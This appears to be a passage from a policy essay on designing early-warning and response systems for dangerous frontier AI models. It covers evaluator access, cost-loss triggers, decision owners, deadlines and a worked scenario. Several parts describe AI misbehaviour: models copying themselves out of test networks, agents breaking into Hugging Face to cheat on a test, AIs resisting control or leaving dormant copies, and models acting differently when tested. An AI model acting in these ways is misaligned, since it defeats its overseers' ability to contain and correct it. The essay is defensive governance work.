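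| METR and Transluce at OpenAI | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings |

OpenAI's evaluators also see less. Apollo has six people for four months, and METR's first task covers a single training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

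For a warning system, what evaluators may publish matters less than what they may tell a regulator in private. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a fair reason to keep information from competitors, but not from the AI Office, which does not build models. A law could let evaluators send their full evidence to a named official, whatever their contract with the company says. This would also settle a point that the companies have left open. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can report incidents, but that there are no standards yet for how they should report their findings.

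Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), which also reports that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all large developers, distributed by a public body, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

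If evaluators were not seeing enough, outsiders would keep discovering incidents first, as happened with RubyGems. A regulator could spot the problem earlier by counting how often companies refuse evaluators' requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to refuse individual requests from METR.

### Who may warn

A system can let a single person or a small group issue a warning, or it can require a majority of a panel to agree first, as the EU panel must. A warning backed by a majority is hard to dismiss, but a majority takes time to assemble. A single evaluator can warn within minutes but may be mistaken or have a grudge.

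Who may issue a warning can depend on what action it triggers. One embedded evaluator, or any three members of a scientific panel, could trigger a quick check and a minor, temporary restriction. Withdrawing a model from the market would require an official's decision, and the official would give more weight to a majority vote of the panel.

Employees should also be able to warn, directly or through an evaluator. Under its agreement, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable for publications because it keeps out gossip, but it could obstruct warnings, since a regulator would want to hear from a worried engineer before the company had confirmed anything.

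A year without warnings would be suspicious if journalists had uncovered several incidents in the same period. If officials dismissed nearly every warning, either the threshold for issuing warnings would be too low or officials would not be taking them seriously. Outside reviewers could determine which by examining a sample of the dismissed cases.

### What sets a warning off

A trigger can be an expert's judgement, an event or a probability. An expert can recognise a danger nobody has foreseen, but people can argue about the judgement for weeks. An event, such as a model copying itself out of a test network, is easier to recognise, but somebody has to have listed it as a trigger beforehand. A probability threshold can in principle cover any danger, and it can be set using the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to decide when a forecast justifies precautions.

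Suppose that acting costs C, that it would prevent a loss of L, and that the harm has a probability of p. Waiting then costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. Acting is cheaper on average if p × L is greater than C, which is the same as:

p > C ÷ L

For example, a $50 million pause that would prevent a $2.5 billion loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 2%, because 50 ÷ 2,500 = 0.02. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss without a pause is $75 million, so pausing saves $25 million on average. At 1%, the expected loss is only $25 million, so pausing costs $25 million more than it saves on average.

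Most alarms from a 2% trigger will be false. If officials paused 100 models that each had a 3% chance of causing the harm, about 97 of the pauses would be unnecessary. The officials would still be right to order all 100, because the pauses would cost $5 billion and prevent about $7.5 billion in losses. But they would struggle to defend the policy, since there is a better than even chance that the first 20 pauses would all be unnecessary. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

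If dangerous models are rare, most of the alarms from even a good test can be false. Suppose that 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous. A test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. It classifies 90% of the models correctly, but only nine of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

This is a strong argument for graded responses. After each alarm, officials could have the developer suspend access to the model for a few days while another team retests it, at a cost of $2 million, instead of ordering a $50 million pause. If the retest is as accurate as the original test and their errors are independent, it will flag about eight of the nine dangerous models and 10 of the 99 harmless ones.

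| | Pause after every alarm | Lock, retest, then pause if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Full pauses | 108 | About 18 |
| Share of pauses that are necessary | 8% | 45% |
| Cost of acting | $5.4 billion | About $1.1 billion |
| Expected number of dangerous models missed | 1 | 1.9 |

The retest saves about $4.3 billion but misses almost one more dangerous model, which adds an expected loss of $2.25 billion. The graded response is therefore about $2 billion cheaper overall. A model that the retest clears still has a 1% chance of being dangerous, but that is below the 2% trigger, so officials can release it. The benefit depends on the retest being independent, because a team that reused a flawed test would mostly repeat its mistakes.

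The cost-loss rule is much less useful if the probabilities are guesses. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even for the next few months. If one expert estimates the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, officials would wait on the first estimate and pause on the second. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The threshold rises to 10% if the pause would prevent $500 million in losses, and falls to 0.2% if it would prevent $25 billion. Because both estimates can vary so widely, anyone who wants a particular answer can probably find numbers that produce it.

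The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the pause would suffer the loss. A developer that expected to pay only $100 million of the damage would find the $50 million pause worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 50%. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation to the developer.

The rule is therefore better for designing a policy than for deciding an urgent case. It shows that a cheap step needs very little evidence: a $2 million lock is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a $2.5 billion loss is above 0.08%. In an actual case, officials would do better to rely on events they can observe, including the kind that Gomez and colleagues want developers to report before any harm occurs.

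Even a numerical trigger can be disputed. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

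When a measurement is this uncertain, whoever applies the threshold largely decides the result. An outside evaluator should therefore apply it, and a near miss should count as crossing the threshold if the next step requires few resources. According to White, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. That limit would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to measure the speed.

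Regulators should be suspicious if many companies' results fall just below a threshold. They should also watch for a drop in the number of tests, since a developer can avoid a trigger by not testing for the danger. Rules that base a trigger on test results should therefore also require developers to run the tests.

### Who owns the decision

A company's safety chief can act fastest, but may have to choose between public safety and the company's launch date. A minister has democratic authority but little time or technical knowledge. A committee knows more, but each member can wait for the others, as donor governments did in Somalia. For the first few days, the best owner for a warning is probably a duty officer at the regulator, with a named deputy. A more senior official should decide on any long or expensive restriction.

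An owner also needs the means to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes how a government can find out which means it lacks. The paper defines 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model or containing the computers it runs on. It then sets out a plan to rate each capability in 28 crisis scenarios on whether it would help, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it.

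The researchers have rated only 13 capabilities for responding to AI crises so far. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a successful response required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had most of them might still fail. All but one of the capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The researchers did the ratings themselves, at most twice per capability, so the numbers are weak evidence. But they also recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, which costs little and would be sensible even if the numbers changed. In Britain, nobody yet has the job of working out which capabilities the whole government needs for AI.

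The same paper objects to planning around predicted threats. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country did not prepare for a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads through people without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. A new danger from AI could easily fall outside such a list. By the same reasoning, a warning system with triggers only for viruses, hacking and escaped models could miss a different kind of threat.

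This objection is strong against a system that relies only on a list of triggers. But planning by capability does not remove the need for triggers, and its proponents acknowledge that it does not supply any. It also depends on somebody choosing the scenarios. When the United States drew up 15 for its planning, 12 involved terrorism. A reasonable compromise is to have specific triggers for the dangers people can name, and to let evaluators warn on their own judgement about anything else. The owner, deadlines and telephone numbers would be the same in both cases, so they would still be useful if the predictions were wrong.

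An unannounced exercise would quickly show whether a system has a real owner. Someone could ring the regulator on a Sunday and ask who can order a developer to lock a model. The system has no owner if the person who answers does not know, or if two agencies each name the other.

### How long the owner has

A short deadline limits the harm but leaves less time to check the evidence. Part of the response can be automatic, so that it starts before anyone decides what to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to two kinds of loss of control. In an accident, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, automatic "circuit-breakers" would activate immediately and reset quickly, like a stock exchange trading halt. If an AI is deliberately working against human control, people would instead authorise increasingly severe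 measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Otherwise, the AI might leave dormant copies of itself and return once the restrictions ended.

The proposed measures fall into three classes of severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating a system. More severe measures include shutting down networks and cutting off the AI's access to computing power. The most extreme is shutting down electricity supplies, which could itself kill many people, so Gruetzemacher would accept it only to prevent an existential catastrophe.

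In the first few hours, however, it may be difficult to tell an accident from deliberate resistance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose, but apparently to cheat on a test rather than to escape human control permanently. It therefore makes sense to start with an automatic lock in both cases and let people decide the next step once they know more.

Other plans concentrate on preparing for these decisions. Gruetzemacher summarises two from the American research organisation RAND. Somani and colleagues emphasise organisations' readiness and coordination between the many parties involved, and Boudreaux and colleagues outline the institutions that governments would need to set up first. RAND's Michael Vermeer has examined last resorts, including shutting down the internet. Charlotte Stix, a member of the EU's scientific panel, and colleagues at Apollo wrote a plan that Gruetzemacher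 considers more specific. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* criticises RAND's work for covering one type of danger in depth and omitting the rest. That criticism is fair for a complete national plan, but less fair for a plan for loss of control, which may need measures that would be useless against a new virus.

For a warning about a single model, an hour to lock it and three days to decide what to do next seem realistic. The AI Office's two weeks would be too long for a model that can copy itself, though they might suit a dispute about whether a model has systemic risk. Officials should be able to extend a deadline only once, with the restriction still in place. If they extended nearly every deadline, the deadlines would be too short or the office would have too few staff.

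### Who hears about it next

The owner of a warning could tell a higher authority, other governments, other developers or everyone. Telling everyone lets people protect themselves but may also help an attacker, so the people who can contain the danger should be told first. For example, if a model has copied itself to rented computers, the company that rents them out can switch them off.

These people could act more easily if they already knew what the others would do. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans.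 For instance, a cloud provider with nobody on duty at night might discover that a developer was counting on it to shut down a runaway model within an hour.

Part of the reasoning comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they don't know exactly where the danger threshold is, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will pay enough and sees no point in paying alone. AI companies and governments also disagree about where the danger begins, but they could at least tell one another what they would do if they thought it had arrived.

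Isaak Mengesha, who proposed the registry, acknowledges most of its obvious weaknesses. Companies could file impressive plans that they lack the means or the intention to carry out. Governments might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Rival states are unlikely to share their plans, and some details would have to stay secret. Mengesha suggests starting with one country or a pair of allies, such as Britain and the United States, and testing the plans in regular exercises. This is a good idea because even a partial registry would give its members useful information, and exercises would expose plans that exist only on paper.

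If officials, cloud providers or allied governments repeatedly learned of incidents from the press, the list of people to tell would need correcting.

### What happens if nobody decides

If the owner misses the deadline, the system can do nothing, pass the decision to someone more senior, or keep a restriction in place. Doing nothing avoids harming an innocent company but rewards officials for ignoring difficult warnings. Escalating helps only if the senior official is not also too busy or afraid to decide. A restriction protects the public in the meantime, but it could keep a harmless model off the market just because someone forgot an email.

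The best default is probably to keep the temporary lock on and pass the decision to a more senior official, while letting the company ask a judge to lift the lock within 24 hours. The lock should stay on because the company has a strong motive to press a slow official and plenty of lawyers to do it, while the public has no such lawyers and may not know about the danger.

A financial penalty could provide a further default. Under Mengesha's proposal, companies might put up a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when one of their own triggers was met. If a developer had promised to pause after a certain test result, and the pause would cost $50 million, a $60 million bond would make pausing the cheaper choice, even if the developer thought the danger was very unlikely. The bond works only if an outsider decides whether the trigger has been met.

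Voluntary promises are a less reliable default. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause development and now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. That is understandable for a company in a race, but if every developer had the same policy, each could wait for the others to act.

Officials should rarely leave a case to the default. If most restrictions continued only because nobody had made a decision, officials would be using the default to avoid responsibility, and companies would rightly complain.

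### A dangerous result on a Friday

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a new model in the EU on Tuesday 9 March 2027. At 4 pm on Friday 5 March (1 am on Saturday in Brussels), an outside evaluator working in the developer's San Francisco office finds that the model copied itself out of a sealed test network in three of 20 runs. It reached only a decoy server that the evaluators had set up, so nobody has been harmed. Locking the model away for a few days would cost $2 million, and delaying the launch by a month would cost $50 million.

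The evaluator immediately alerts the company's duty safety officer and the AI Office's duty officer. A model copying itself out of a test network is a trigger, so she does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or estimate a probability. By 5 pm, the company's officer has locked the model, so staff can no longer connect it to the internet, use it as an agent or move its weights.

The AI Office's duty officer wakes to the alert. By 5 am in Brussels, four hours after the result, he has opened a case, checked that the lock is on and called the evaluator. The company is on the other side of the world and its launch is three days away, so waiting until Monday morning would have lost him most of the available time.

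At 8 am on Saturday in San Francisco, 16 hours after the result, a second team of evaluators starts repeating the test with its own software. By 4 pm the company has sent the AI Office the full, unredacted records. The duty officer tells Britain's AISI and the American center what kind of escape to look for, because the company plans to launch the model in their countries too.

On Sunday at 4 pm, 48 hours after the result, the second team reports that the model escaped again, in two of 20 runs. Using the invented figures from earlier, the chance that the danger is real has risen from 8% to 45%. But the head of the AI Office doesn't need to trust these figures, because two teams have now independently seen the model escape.

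On Monday morning in Brussels, she hears from the company, both teams and three members of the scientific panel. The company proposes to add a monitoring program and launch on time. At 6 pm, 65 hours after the result, she decides to delay the launch for up to a month. The company may launch sooner if outside testers run the improved system 200 times without an escape. Passing this test would suggest that the model escapes in fewer than about 1.5% of such runs, provided it does not behave differently when it recognises a test, but it would not prove that the system was safe.

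If the second team had found no escape and no other sign of danger, she could have unlocked the model on Monday. The false alarm would have cost $2 million, but the company could still have launched the model on Tuesday as planned.

| Deadline after the result | Step and owner | If the owner does nothing | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The evaluator tells the company and the AI Office | The testing software alerts both | Yes, to override confidentiality agreements |
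| 1 hour | The company's duty safety officer locks the model | The lock switches on automatically | Yes, to make it compulsory before release |
| 4 hours | The AI Office's duty officer opens a case | The alert goes to the head of the AI Office | No, only a staff rota |
| 16 hours | The company's duty safety officer gives a second team access | The lock stays on | Yes, to guarantee access this quickly before release |
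| 24 hours | The company's chief executive sends the full records | The lock stays on, and daily fines begin | Yes, because the model is unreleased and no harm has occurred |
| 24 hours | The AI Office's duty officer tells partner institutes | The head of the AI Office has to tell them | Probably, to share confidential information, along with an agreement between the governments |
| 48 hours | The second team's leader reports the retest | The original result stands | No, a contract could require it |
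| 72 hours | The head of the AI Office unlocks the model or delays the launch | The lock stays on, and the EU's technology commissioner decides | Yes, to restrict a model before release |
| 14 days | The commissioner publishes the reasons, without dangerous details | The scientific panel may publish its own summary | Yes, to make publication a duty |

Most of the steps need new law because the model is unreleased and has not harmed anyone. The Commission has suggested that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which might bring some of the steps within its existing powers, but a company could challenge that interpretation in court. Until the law changes, a developer could agree to the lock, the retest and the private reports in its contracts with evaluators, but it could later withdraw, possibly just before an important launch.

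The system could also fail in ways that a new law would not prevent. A capable model might get around the lock, so the company would need a physical way to disconnect its computers. The company might also schedule its riskiest tests after the launch, so the duty to test has to apply before release. And at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the AI Office would get about 12 calls for every model that was really dangerous. It would need enough duty officers to answer all of them, including outside office hours.
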